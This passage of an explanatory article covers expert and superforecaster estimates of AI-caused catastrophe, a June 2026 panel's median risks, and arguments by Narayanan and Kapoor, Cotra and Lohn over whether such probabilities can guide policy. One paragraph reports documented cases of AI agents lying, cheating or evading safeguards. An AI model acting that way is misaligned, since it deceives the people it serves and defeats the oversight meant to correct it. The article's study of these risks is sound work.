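The project also does not rule out motivated reasoning in either group. The sceptics had already put low estimates on record, and some of the concerned participants worked professionally on AI safety. Neither group risked being proved wrong soon about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also wondered whether temperament played a part, because the sceptics met more of their deadlines and spent longer on each question.

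A better test will come in 2030. Each participant has recorded how much certain events would change their estimate, so the researchers can check whether the estimates change as predicted. A sceptic would look biased if they had said a finding would raise their estimate tenfold and then explained it away. The test is still imperfect, because people predict their own reactions badly. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them became less worried during the project as governments began to respond.

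### The June 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger panel of experts. In a survey that ended on 10 June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
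|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' median answers, and "rapid" means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Calculating an overall risk also requires the probability of each scenario. The 23% from the panel's corrected survey question can't be used for this, because it was a forecast of how panellists would vote. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress were equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at about 6%.

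The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters' doubts about extinction do not come from a belief that AI is harmless. The median member of the public gave 35%.

### Should governments use these numbers?

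In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI were too unreliable to inform policy. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from old craters and the orbits of known asteroids. There is no comparable record of AI destroying civilizations, and no tested theory of how it would happen. Forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement. They prefer policies that are worth having even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

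Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes the risk of extinction seriously, has some sympathy with them. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court that excludes hearsay even when it is true. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and scientists took about eighty years to reach a rough consensus. But she thinks relaxing the rules would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than sensible laws on AI. The CDC's page on vaccines and autism suggests her fear is reasonable.

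Cotra also thinks this caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI is changing faster than scientists can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomized trial in which AI tools seemed to slow programmers down. When it tried to study newer tools, people dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI. Cotra hopes that scientists can still agree on the dangers in time, since researchers have already documented thousands of cases of AI agents lying, cheating or evading safeguards. Her argument supports collecting evidence faster, but it does little to defend the existing probability estimates.

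Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) would still ask experts for probabilities, but would ask for more than that. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the "belief" in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who judges only by the visible sides would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much the person doesn't know.

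Lohn uses this method to show that the sceptics and the concerned could have seen equally strong evidence *for* catastrophe. He calculates the probability of catastrophe as *C*/(*C* + *N*), where *C* is the weight of evidence for it and *N* is the weight against, and treats any remaining weight as ignorance.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
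| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

The weights are hypothetical. Nobody asked the participants in 2023 for theirs, and their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

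The questions are easy to ask and would probably reveal a good deal, but the extra numbers have problems. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Lohn's calculation gives a combined belief of 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it gives 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule. Plausibility is also high for almost anything people know little about. Opposing movements could therefore quote the same expert correctly but report different numbers, with the one arguing that the risk is high using plausibility and the one arguing that it is low using belief.

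Governments can make some decisions without settling the dispute. Suppose a precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe and costs one two-thousandth as much as the catastrophe would. It is worthwhile by the earlier formula, *F*/(*F* + *M*), if the risk is above about 0.05%, so even the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% would justify it. If it costs one-fiftieth as much, the threshold is about 2%, and only the concerned group's estimate would justify it. A requirement to report serious AI incidents might cost little enough for both groups to accept, but a long ban on building more capable systems probably would not.
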